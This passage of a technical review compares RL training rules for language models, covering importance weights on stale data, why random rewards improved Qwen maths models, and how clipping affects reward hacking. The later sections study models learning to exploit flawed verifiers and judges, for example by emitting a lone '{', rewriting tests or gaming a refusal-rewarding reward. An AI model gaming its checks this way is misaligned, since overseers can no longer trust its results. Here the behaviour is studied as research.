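Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *GEPO*, a different group from the developers of CTPO, studied training over the internet, where one machine updates the model and four others generate responses. Simulated network delays lasted up to 1,800 seconds, which left the data up to 64 updates behind. Their algorithm, Group Expectation Policy Optimization, divides by one number for the whole group of responses:

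$$\text{weight}_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_jq_j^2\big/\sum_jq_j},$$

where $q_j$ is the probability of response $j$ under the behaviour policy and $p_i$ that of response $i$ under the current policy. These must be length-normalised probabilities, because the authors put the denominator at about 0.43 and the raw probability of a long response is practically zero. A single improbable response can no longer produce a huge weight by making the denominator tiny.

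GEPO's weight corrects for the difference between policies, but it also favours responses to which the model assigns higher probability, even on fresh data. If two responses have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 and the policies are identical, the denominator is $0.8/1.2\approx0.67$ and the weights are 1.2 and 0.6, whereas the other weights in this report would all be 1.

The next table gives the best and the final average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

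| Model and delay | GRPO | GSPO | GEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no delay | 44.2 → 19.0 | 44.6 → 24.3 | 44.9 → 41.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, up to 64 updates | 38.9 → 37.7 | 42.0 → 20.9 | 43.5 → 43.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, up to 64 updates | 56.6 → 55.8 | 58.4 → 46.4 | 62.6 → 60.8 |

GEPO had the highest final score in every row, although on the larger model GRPO fell less from its peak (0.8 points, against 1.8 for GEPO). On the smaller model, GRPO collapsed in the run without delay but hardly declined in the delayed run, the opposite of what staleness alone would produce. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on KL divergence only in the delayed runs. GEPO also depended on this penalty, since its final score on the smaller model fell from 43.5 to 25.1 when they cut the penalty's coefficient from 0.005 to 0.001. Even with the penalty, CISPO fell from a peak of 34.5 to a final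 score of 16.9.

The collapses in runs without delay may also involve a mismatch between the generator and the training engine that the importance weights did not correct. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the old probabilities in the training engine, so the weights left out any difference between the two engines. Their generator also excluded improbable tokens. When they relaxed one of the sampling limits, GEPO's late decline shrank from 3.5 points to 0.8.

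### Token weights in long asynchronous runs

Hu and colleagues' algorithm, FlashREINFORCE, shows that token weights can remain stable for thousands of updates on stale data. It samples one response per prompt, subtracts the average reward of the batch, and makes one update with each batch. It has no PPO clipping. For each token, it compares the probability $p$ under the behaviour policy with the probability $q$ under the current policy:

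$$d=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For each token in a response, $d$ is the KL divergence computed over two outcomes, the model writing that token or writing any other. FlashREINFORCE averages $d$ over the response and discards the response if the average exceeds a threshold.

With token weights and a filter, training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on data about four updates old stayed stable for 6,000 updates, and average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. A run with the same token weights but no filter did not collapse either, but it stopped improving after about 4,000 updates and scored 30.6% near the end.

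Qwen3-30B-A3B remained stable for 1,450 updates when trained with the filter and Rollout Routing Replay on data about eight updates old. It averaged 66.4% on three tests that allowed Python. A run with neither the filter nor replay still averaged 64.0% at update 1,000. This is surprising because clipping and replay were both essential in the MiniRL experiments. However, the responses were shorter here, and Hu and colleagues did not lower the generator's precision as a stress test. The number of updates is also a poor measure of how far the policy has moved since the data was generated, because eight small updates can change a policy less than two large ones. A slow failure may take more than 1,000 updates to appear.

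Overall, the evidence ties stability more closely to the size of the uncorrected mismatch than to whether weights are applied per token or per sequence. GSPO and GRPO have each been stable in some settings and collapsed in others, while reducing the mismatch often helps even when the unit of the weight stays the same. Better route matching helped GRPO, and a stronger penalty helped GEPO. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* found that controlling the age of responses improved learning on six mathematics benchmarks. Hu and colleagues compared a single update on each fresh batch of 128 responses with four successive updates on a batch of 512, using the same weights, filter and total data. Accuracy averaged 28.45% with single updates and 26.80% with successive updates.

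The best evidence that the choice of unit matters comes from filtering. Hu and colleagues applied the same threshold of 0.001 to whole responses in one run and to single tokens in another. The run that filtered responses was stable for 2,160 updates, while the run that filtered tokens had collapsed by update 1,237, with an entropy of 5.6. They explain that a dropped token is still part of the context for the tokens after it.

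The same threshold is much stricter for tokens, though. A change in probability from 0.50 to 0.53 gives $d\approx0.0018$, so the token filter drops a token whose weight is only 1.06. The filter also ignores the sign of the advantage, so it removes updates that would bring a probability back. Yao and colleagues' two-sided clipping rule ignored the sign too, and training with it also tended to collapse. Filtering by response does not prevent collapse if the range is too narrow. When Hu and colleagues accepted only responses whose length-normalised weight was between 0.999 and 1.001, they lost up to 99% of their data, and training collapsed.

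## What random rewards reveal about the training rule

Suppose a coin toss decides the reward, whatever the model answers. The rewards then contain no information about which responses are better, so any change in the model must come from the training rule or from chance. In 2025 several groups trained language models this way, and some of the models became much better at mathematics tests. The leading explanation is token-level clipping, which can cause training on random rewards to consistently reinforce what the model already does. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement it explains.

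### Why the average update should be zero

Let $g$ be a response's weighted gradient before the trainer multiplies it by the advantage $A$. With random rewards, $A$ is independent of the response, and it averages to zero because the trainer subtracts the group average. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,g]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[g]=0.$$

This holds for all four importance weights and for capped weights. The drift that capped weights usually cause also averages out, because a random advantage averages to zero after every prefix. The argument requires that the model has not already trained on the response's own reward, and that the rule for computing $g$ does not depend on the sign of the advantage. PPO's clipping rule breaks the second condition, because whether it drops a token depends on that sign.

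Even when the average update is zero, the random updates in a single run add up to a random walk that can leave the model better or worse. One run that improves is therefore weak evidence of a bias, and a fair test needs many runs.

### How token-level clipping favours common tokens

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, derived what clipping does to this average. Outside the clipping range, PPO's rule keeps only the pushes that lead back towards it. Averaged over the coin tosses, a token's gradient $w_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is multiplied by

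$$\begin{cases}+b & \text{if } w_t<1-\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le w_t\le1+\varepsilon,\\ -b & \text{if } w_t>1+\varepsilon,\end{cases}$$

where $b$ is half the average size of the advantage, or about 0.48 for a fair coin and groups of 16 responses.

The training rule favors common tokens because no probability can exceed 1. When the ratio of new to old probability has an upper limit of 1.2, a token with an old probability above $1/1.2\approx0.83$ can never reach that limit, so it is never subject to the downward pressure on probability that rarer tokens can face.

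Rare tokens are also pushed up if their weight falls below the lower limit, so the ceiling alone does not prove that they lose probability on average. Suppose the next word is "thus" with probability 0.85 or "so" with probability 0.15, and random updates are equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds of "so" by 0.4.

| Random change | Probability of "so" | Weight of "so" | Weight of "thus" | Average push on the raw score of "so" |
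|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" gains | 0.208 | 1.39 | 0.93 | −0.165 b |
| "so" loses | 0.106 | 0.71 | 1.05 | +0.095 b |

The two pushes average to −0.035 b, so the rarer word, "so", loses probability on average. This happens because the weight multiplies the gradient by 1.39 when "so" has become more likely and by only 0.71 when it has become less likely. The weight for "thus" stays within the range in both cases, and the probability lost by "so" goes to "thus".

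Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general condition. Let $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ be the chances that the current policy picks a token below the lower limit or above the upper one, and let $S_{\text{low}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ be the average values of $-\log\pi_\theta$ for those tokens. For one idealised form of the update and random rewards, the change in the entropy $H$ after a prefix is proportional to

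$$p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}}-H)-p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}}-H).$$

If the clipped tokens are rarer than the model's typical choice, both brackets are positive, so the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. The signs can differ for other distributions. For example, if two words start at a probability of 0.5 each and one rises to 0.62, that word's $-\log\pi_\theta$ is 0.48 while the entropy is 0.66, so the upper limit raises entropy by pushing the probabilities back towards even. Park and colleagues argue that the clipped tokens are usually rarer than the typical choice in pretrained language models because a few tokens hold most of the probability. They also found that adjusting the two limits controlled entropy with real rewards.

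### Coin-toss rewards on Qwen's mathematics models

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with a clipping range of 0.2 on each side and eight updates per batch. They used the same training problems and settings for every reward. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, and they measured its gain after 300 steps.

| Reward of 1 for | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
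|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
| the most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss | 21.4 |
| any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The model also improved when each response had a 70%, 30% or even 0.1% chance of a random reward, though at different speeds. It did not change when the chance was zero, because every advantage was then zero.

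Shao and colleagues looked for a common behaviour that clipping could have amplified. Before training, 65% of the model's solutions contained Python code, although the model could not run it and wrote down the output it expected. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without code 28% to 35% of the time, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. Writing code seems to contribute to correct answers, since making the untrained model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4%.

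To test the effect of clipping, the team removed it in three ways: switching it off in the software, enlarging the mini-batch so that each batch gave one update, and shrinking the batch to the size of a mini-batch. Runs with clipping improved consistently across random seeds, and their average token probability rose. Without clipping, the average token probability hardly changed, and the runs showed no meaningful improvement on average.

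The comparison has weaknesses. Runs with clipping switched off varied widely, and some reached high accuracy. Runs with one update per batch were steadier, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to change, whatever the cause.

Other model families gained little from random rewards or became worse. Shao and colleagues explain this with the same mechanism, because amplifying a common behaviour helps only if the behaviour is good. OLMo2-7B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote code in 98% of its solutions, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its solutions without code. Llama models wrote no code for training to amplify. In 2025 Shao and colleagues still called clipping a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work, but their revised version of February 2026 presents clipping as the explanation.

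### Evidence against the clipping explanation

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), who are not the group that developed the Hölder method, repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* with the same model, training problems and main settings, and got the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping also affected only about 0.1% of tokens on average, and never more than 0.2%.

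They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper limit. This ratio doesn't establish that the correction is negligible, because with random rewards the unclipped part averages to zero. Its cumulative effect grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the effect of a steady push grows in proportion to the number of updates. A perfectly steady push 17 times smaller would therefore catch up after about 300 updates. The clipping correction is not perfectly steady and the true ratio may be higher, so the calculation cannot show that clipping matters either, and the training runs are stronger evidence.

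The two groups do agree on how clipping affects the model's probabilities. Chen and colleagues found that entropy rose without clipping and fell with it, which fits the rise in average token probability that Shao and colleagues saw. Part of the change in entropy occurs even when the average gradient is zero, because probabilities depend nonlinearly on the parameters. For a choice between two options, Chen and colleagues calculated that unclipped random updates lower entropy on average if the likelier option has a probability below about 0.82, and raise it if the probability is above that.

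Lower entropy did not reliably mean higher accuracy. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on harder competition problems with random rewards, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement. A Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps without clipping, but its gradients exploded at around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply. The same model also improved with clipping and did not collapse, so clipping helped keep training stable but was not necessary for the improvement.

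Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage to them. They define damage as the advantage that correct responses would have received from accurate rewards, minus the advantage they receive from random ones. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, the expected damage is $n(G-n)/G$. For a group of 16, this is 4 with eight correct responses and about 0.94 with either 15 or one. In every case, random rewards give the correct responses an average advantage of zero. The formula therefore helps explain why accurate models fluctuate less, but not why they would improve.

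Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards to compare algorithms. Its accuracy stayed flat under two methods that follow the true gradient more closely than GRPO, one of them REINFORCE with the average of the other responses as its baseline. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. The researchers then tested the algorithms on a problem without language, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO came to favour the option that was more probable at the start, while REINFORCE did not. This supports the claim that GRPO is biased towards behaviour that is already common, but the mixed results on mathematics give little reason to expect that the bias will usually help.

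### Leaked tests, prompts and the starting model

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the rate was zero for both models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Accurate rewards brought steady improvement on these, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Shao and colleagues likewise found that most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which came out after the models.

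Contamination and clipping can both be part of one explanation. Wu and colleagues argue that a memorised answer consists of high-probability tokens, which token-level clipping favours. In their harder arithmetic problems, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5. The clipping range for such a token is 0.4 to 0.6, and small random updates seldom push its probability outside that range, so clipping has little effect.

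Some of the improvement may only be recovery from an unsuitable prompt. When Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of Latin filler text before each problem, the untrained model's score rose to 68.8%, a gain almost as large as the one from training on random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format greatly reduced the base model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored what the format had taken away. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such studies with official or standardised evaluations, and their list of discrepancies includes *Spurious Rewards*.

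Random rewards can also produce gains without leaked problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the developers of FSPO, reports improvements on synthetic arithmetic. The study compared two versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from early in a second stage that used more carefully selected data. Both versions trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination.

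| Responses written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| earlier version | earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| earlier version | later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| later version | earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| later version | later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical data, so the quality of the responses cannot fully explain the gains. Mao and colleagues conclude that training can draw out abilities that a model has but does not yet use reliably. Chance also played a large part. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5-point average, and the other 15 runs gained an average of only about 0.4 points. The last row cannot depend so heavily on one run, but a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points and can gain up to 86.5,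 so random changes could raise the average without any bias in the training rule.

Another experiment replaced the problems with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one run with random rewards. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. Random tokens cannot teach a model arithmetic or remind it of a particular answer, which suggests that training changed how the model responds to the instruction.

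These experiments varied the model and the prompt but not the clipping rule, so they do not settle the dispute between Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The bias in the average update follows from the formula, and several groups have seen the predicted loss of entropy. It is much less certain how much of the improvement in accuracy comes from this bias.

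### What the same reasoning predicts for GSPO

The preference for common tokens depends on some of them being unable to reach the upper limit. A response is certain to stay below GSPO's upper limit of 1.0004 only if the geometric mean of its old token probabilities was above $1/1.0004\approx0.9996$. For a 1,000-token response, this requires a total probability of at least about 0.67, which is practically impossible for long reasoning. At an entropy of 0.37, the starting value in one of the runs by Hu and colleagues, the geometric mean is only about 0.69. Almost every response can therefore cross the limit, whether its tokens are common or rare.

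The example with "so" and "thus" roughly illustrates the difference. If the word is in a 1,000-token response, the other tokens vary as in the earlier calculations with $d=0.001$, and clipping uses GSPO's published range, the average push on "so" is about −0.059 b after it has gained probability and +0.048 b after it has lost probability. These figures are before the division by length that GRPO and GSPO share. The two average to −0.005 b, about a seventh of the −0.035 b under token-level clipping. The tilt is much smaller because GSPO multiplies both pushes by a weight very close to 1, and because the rest of the response mostly determines whether clipping occurs.

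The pull towards the older policy remains under GSPO. With $d=0.001$, the average response's importance weight is already below GSPO's lower clipping limit. Below that limit, clipping removes updates that would make a response less likely and keeps those that would make it more likely, which makes the model imitate its older responses. Random rewards could therefore still have a systematic effect under GSPO, but they would slow the model's movement away from the older policy rather than favour common tokens.

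This prediction is an inference from the clipping formulas. The experiments described above do not test it because none used GSPO. A direct test would train the same model with random rewards under both algorithms, using many seeds and the same number of updates. It would measure accuracy, entropy, and the share of solutions with code. The gains should largely disappear under GSPO if token-level clipping causes them, but should be similar under both algorithms if they come from chance and from abilities the model already has.

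## Whether the choice of weight affects reward hacking

A model can't exploit a coin-toss reward, but most practical rewards are informative but flawed, so a model can learn to earn them without doing the task. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 20 rounds of GRPO raised the share of answers that a flawed verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The choice of importance weight could change how fast a model learns such an exploit, though the evidence is indirect, and even a perfect weight would not fix the flaw in the reward.

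### Measured reward and true reward

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe reward hacking as optimising an imperfect measured reward in a way that leads to poor results on the true one. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected measured reward of a policy and $J^*(\pi)$ its expected true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

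$$J(\pi')>J(\pi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad J^*(\pi')<J^*(\pi).$$

Skalse and colleagues proved that, when every stochastic policy is available, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Almost any imperfect reward is therefore hackable in principle. Their definition of hackability depends only on the rewards and the available policies, not on the training algorithm, but an importance weight can affect which of those policies training reaches and how soon.

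*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as hacking only if its true reward falls below that of a base policy. For a language model, the base policy would naturally be the model before reinforcement learning.

### Why a rare exploit might depend on clipping

The argument that the choice of weight affects reward hacking starts from how rare exploits are. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sampled 174,760 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to mathematics problems. They looked for 14 kinds of text that can fool a language-model judge, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", and found 19 cases. At 256 responses per training step, this rate would produce about one case every 36 steps. In control runs of 300 steps, no exploit took hold.

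When a rare exploit does succeed on a hard problem, it may be the only success in its group. In a group of 16 with one reward of 1, the average is 1/16 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{15}/16$, so the advantage is

$$\frac{1-1/16}{\sqrt{15}/16}=\sqrt{15}\approx3.87.$$

When one response in a group of 16 succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.87 and each of the 15 failures about −0.26. If half of the group had succeeded, each success would get 1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that PPO's rule limits the weight but not the advantage, so the factor of 3.87 enters the gradient in full.

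To study exploits that models do learn, Lyu and colleagues planted them in the data for a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They then compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs, the model learned an exploit on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. With groups of eight responses, an accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The hard and easy sets also came from different sources, but the difference persisted on problems from a single source.

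An exploit becomes more likely on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's other responses. In one run, the judge accepted 26% of all answers at the start, and an exploit that it accepted 30% of the time stayed rare.

The last step of the argument is that token clipping slows hacking, because it restrains rare tokens much more than common ones. With the upper limit of 1.27 that Zheng and colleagues used for GRPO, a token that starts at probability 0.01 gets no further upward push once it reaches 0.0127, until the next batch resets the comparison. An exploit that begins with a rare token would therefore have to grow in small steps, and an algorithm without token clipping might learn it faster.

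### How much token clipping can slow an exploit

The limit compounds from batch to batch. If every batch raises the token's probability by the maximum allowed, it rises from 0.01 to more than 0.5 in 17 batches, a short time in a run of several hundred. Lyu and colleagues also trained against an artificial judge that accepted every answer outside the required box. The exploit took hold only at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. Their upper limit of 1.28 would have allowed much faster growth, so the limit was not the main obstacle.

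How often the model earned a reward with the exploit mattered more. Lyu and colleagues call this the exposure and calculate it as the number of responses per step, times the share that contain the exploit, times the judge's acceptance rate. In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the first exploit to do so had the highest exposure. The number of steps it needed was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. Every run used the same clipping range, so these experiments did not test whether another range would have changed the timing.

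Clipping also has little effect while an exploit is still very rare. Suppose a trainer splits each batch into four mini-batches and uses every response once. If only one response contains the exploit, no earlier update on that batch has rewarded it, so its weight is probably close to 1 and it contributes its full advantage of 3.87. Clipping has more effect when several responses in a batch contain the exploit. Two of them in the first mini-batch might raise the probability of the exploit's first token from 0.01 to 0.013, and PPO's rule would then exclude that token in later rewarded responses from the update. A trainer that reuses the same response for several updates can reach the clipping limit sooner.

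This kind of restraint has little effect on exploits that are already common. In the experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the verifier wrongly accepted about 39% of answers before GRPO began. A limit of 1.27 lets a choice with that probability rise to about 0.50 in the first batch, and the limit has no effect after the third.

The limit depends on a token's probability, not on whether its reward was deserved, so it also slows the learning of rare good behaviour. A valid new method that starts at a probability of 0.01 also stops at 0.0127. *DLER* (2025) found that the upper limit stopped many transitional words important for reasoning, as MiniMax had found with "Wait" and "However". Clipping therefore protects against an exploit only if the exploit is rarer than the valid solutions, and on hard problems the two may be equally rare.

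### What changes when whole responses are clipped

In a preliminary test by Yao and colleagues, GSPO learned almost equally well with and without its importance weight, so any effect of GSPO on hacking would more likely come from its clipping. That effect should depend strongly on response length. Suppose one token in a rewarded response starts with a probability of 0.01 and the other tokens' probabilities don't change. The table shows how far that token's probability can rise before each method's clipping stops the upward push, using clipping limits of 1.27 for GRPO and 1.0004 for GSPO.

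| Length of the response | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 0.0127 | 0.010008 |
| 100 tokens | 0.0127 | 0.0104 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.0127 | 0.0149 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.0127 | 0.0495 |

The two limits are equal at about 600 tokens. GSPO would limit a bare "{" far more tightly than GRPO does, but it would be looser on an exploit inside a long response, such as a coding agent rewriting a test halfway through its work. It would also be looser on rare good behaviour, most of which occurs in long responses.

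These figures are limits rather than predictions. A single update can move a short response well past GSPO's limit before clipping has any effect. In a long response, small changes in the other tokens largely determine whether GSPO clips it.

GRPO can also clip the rare token that begins an exploit and still reinforce the tokens that carry it out, so the model becomes better at finishing the exploit. GSPO clips whole responses, so it keeps or drops all of these tokens together.

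### Image generators in which the upper limit never acted

The most direct evidence that a badly behaved weight can worsen reward hacking comes from image generation. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, studied Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, two versions of GRPO for models that turn random noise into a picture in several steps. At each step, the model draws a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution around its prediction. The importance weight compares the probability of that draw under the current model and the older one. In one dimension, with $\delta$ for the distance between the two predictions in standard deviations and $\epsilon$ for the random noise,

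$$\log w=-\frac{\delta^2}{2}-\delta\,\epsilon.$$

The noise averages to zero, so the logarithm of the weight averages $-\delta^2/2$, and the weights tend to be below 1. In the Flow-GRPO runs, no weight exceeded the upper limit at any step, but many fell below the lower limit at the last step. Clipping therefore removed some of the penalties for poor images and never limited the updates that reinforced rewarded images. The measured reward kept rising while image quality got worse.

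The fix adds $\delta^2/2$ back to the logarithm of the weight, which centres it on zero. It also rescales the logarithm so that one clipping range works for every step. A second change evens out gradient sizes, which had varied about twentyfold between steps. The table compares runs of equal length. The quality score is the average of three automatic raters that were not used as the training reward, scaled so that the untrained model scores 1.

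| Image model and measured reward | Measured reward, original → repaired | Quality, original → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, following instructions about objects | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M, predicted human preference | 23.1 → 23.3 | 1.16 → 1.20 |
| SD3.5-M, rendering text | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
| Flux.1-dev, following instructions about objects | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |
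| Flux.1-dev, rendering text | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

By this measure, quality fell below that of the untrained model in four of the five original runs and two of the repaired ones. Human evaluators also preferred the repaired models' images. The quality score is also flawed, because it rose in the run that rewarded predicted human preference even though that model drew distorted bodies and nearly the same face every time.

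The measured rewards are almost equal, so the repaired models did not avoid hacking simply by learning less. However, they also trained with a lower learning rate and the rebalanced gradients, so the table does not isolate the effect of clipping. In a separate, more informative test on text rendering, centring the weights alone considerably reduced the decline in quality, and rescaling them reduced it further. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot eliminate hacking that comes from flaws in the reward model.

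They attribute the shift to the normal distribution and contrast that distribution with the token probabilities of language models. This contrast is overstated, because the logarithm of a token weight also averages slightly below zero. For a single token, the shift is negligible compared with the spread, but GSPO averages over the response, which shrinks the spread and leaves the shift unchanged.

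The warning for text may therefore apply more to GSPO than to GRPO. The earlier calculation of GSPO's clipping assumed that drift is unrelated to the reward, and it found that GSPO dropped far more penalised responses than rewarded ones. The image generators had the same kind of imbalance. Measuring how often each clipping limit acts in a GSPO run would show whether the imbalance occurs in practice.

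### A different limit on token weights in text

The closest experiment with text changed the form of the limit but kept token weights. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replaced PPO's clipping with a quadratic penalty:

$$w_tA-\frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(w_t-1)^2.$$

For an advantage of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the slope of this expression is positive below a weight of 1.2, zero at 1.2 and negative above it. If a rewarded token's weight exceeds 1.2, the gradient therefore lowers it, whereas PPO only stops raising it.

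They trained Llama-3-8B on a learned model of human preferences, which often favours long answers. The baseline was RLOO with ordinary clipping. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. The baseline's responses grew longer as its reward rose, while the penalty kept length stable. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers, the raw win rates were similar, at 18.2% for RLOO and 17.1% for the penalty. After a correction for length, RLOO's win rate was 7.3% and the penalty's was 11.3%. The score for following precise instructions fell from 59.6 to 47.0 with RLOO and to 55.6 with the penalty.

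The result suggests that the limit on token weights can affect how far a model exploits a preference for length. Reward also rose more slowly with the penalty, so part of the benefit may come from slower learning. A comparison at equal reward, like the one for image generators, would separate these explanations.

### Why comparisons of algorithms do not isolate the weight

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that tested GSPO without its weight) compared GRPO, DAPO and RLOO on a deliberately bad reward. The models, versions of Qwen3-VL, answered questions about images. The reward gave 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal, 1 for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a deduction for length. A much larger model then used the image, the question and a reference answer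 to judge which responses were reward hacking.

With GRPO, between 48% and 53% of responses showed reward hacking across models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With RLOO, the share was 67% to 68%. With DAPO, it was 67.2% on the 2-billion-parameter model, 48.5% on the 4-billion and 45.5% on the 8-billion, so DAPO was about as bad as RLOO on the smallest model and slightly better than GRPO on the largest.

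All three algorithms can use token weights, so comparing them does not test token weights against sequence weights. They also differ in other ways. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, and in these runs its reward included the penalty for drift from a reference model. DAPO averaged the loss differently. Yao and colleagues credit DAPO's results on larger models to its separate upper and lower clipping limits, but they list a single clipping range of 0.2.

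Differences in how GRPO and RLOO compute advantages could explain much of the gap between them. Suppose one response in a group of eight earns 5 and the others earn −1. RLOO gives the best response an advantage of 6, while GRPO gives it $\sqrt7\approx2.65$. If that response earns 1 instead and the others still earn −1, its advantage falls to 2 under RLOO but stays at 2.65 under GRPO. GRPO thus removes the extra incentive for the exact sentence when only one response in the group stands out. Yao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which does not involve importance weights.

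Changing the algorithm does not always affect whether a model learns to hack its reward. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to exploit a loophole under both RLOO and GRPO.

### Hacking without any weighting error

Reward hacking can grow even when the gradient is exact. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) built a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters learned 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the verifier's error rate fixed. Their main experiments used exact averages over the current policy, so there was no stale data, sampling noise or engine mismatch for an importance weight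 to correct.

All the problems share the model's parameters. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem, the update can make that answer more probable on others. When the verifier rejects it, the update pushes it down elsewhere too. Under simplifying assumptions, the net push from other problems has the sign of

$$u-\bar V,$$

where $u$ is the share of problems on which the verifier accepts the wrong answer and $\bar V$ is the model's overall pass rate. An answer accepted on half of the problems would gain from this effect while the model passes 40% of the time, and lose once it passes 60%.

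Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems. The table shows how training changed this share, in percentage points.

| Training | A wrong answer accepted on only one problem | The same wrong answer accepted on all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, learning rate chosen by measured reward | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Exact gradient, next higher learning rate | −9.8 | +60.0 |
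| Sampled GRPO | −10.3 | +66.3 |

The increase of 2.8 points is within its margin of error, but at the higher learning rate the share rose in all ten runs. Li and colleagues also gave each problem its own copy of the transformer so that updates could not spread, and the dependence on sharing disappeared. When the same wrong answer was accepted everywhere, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell by 9 points.

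Better weighting cannot remove this effect, because it can at best recover the exact gradient. It can correct errors like the one in the careful-path example, where stale data favoured a shortcut, but the exact gradient still follows the measured reward, including the verifier's mistakes. The experiment shows this in a very small model, where earlier training had introduced the wrong answers. It does not measure how strongly exploits spread between problems in a large language model.

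A theorem in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) leads to the same conclusion. It covers GRPO on fresh data with two rewards, such as one for correctness and one for brevity. If the model can earn the second more reliably, and the combined reward treats the two equally, the average updates lead to the behaviour that favours the second, whatever the starting policy. The paper's remedy is to change the reward so that it gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. This raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved within four attempts from 22.0% to 58.1%.

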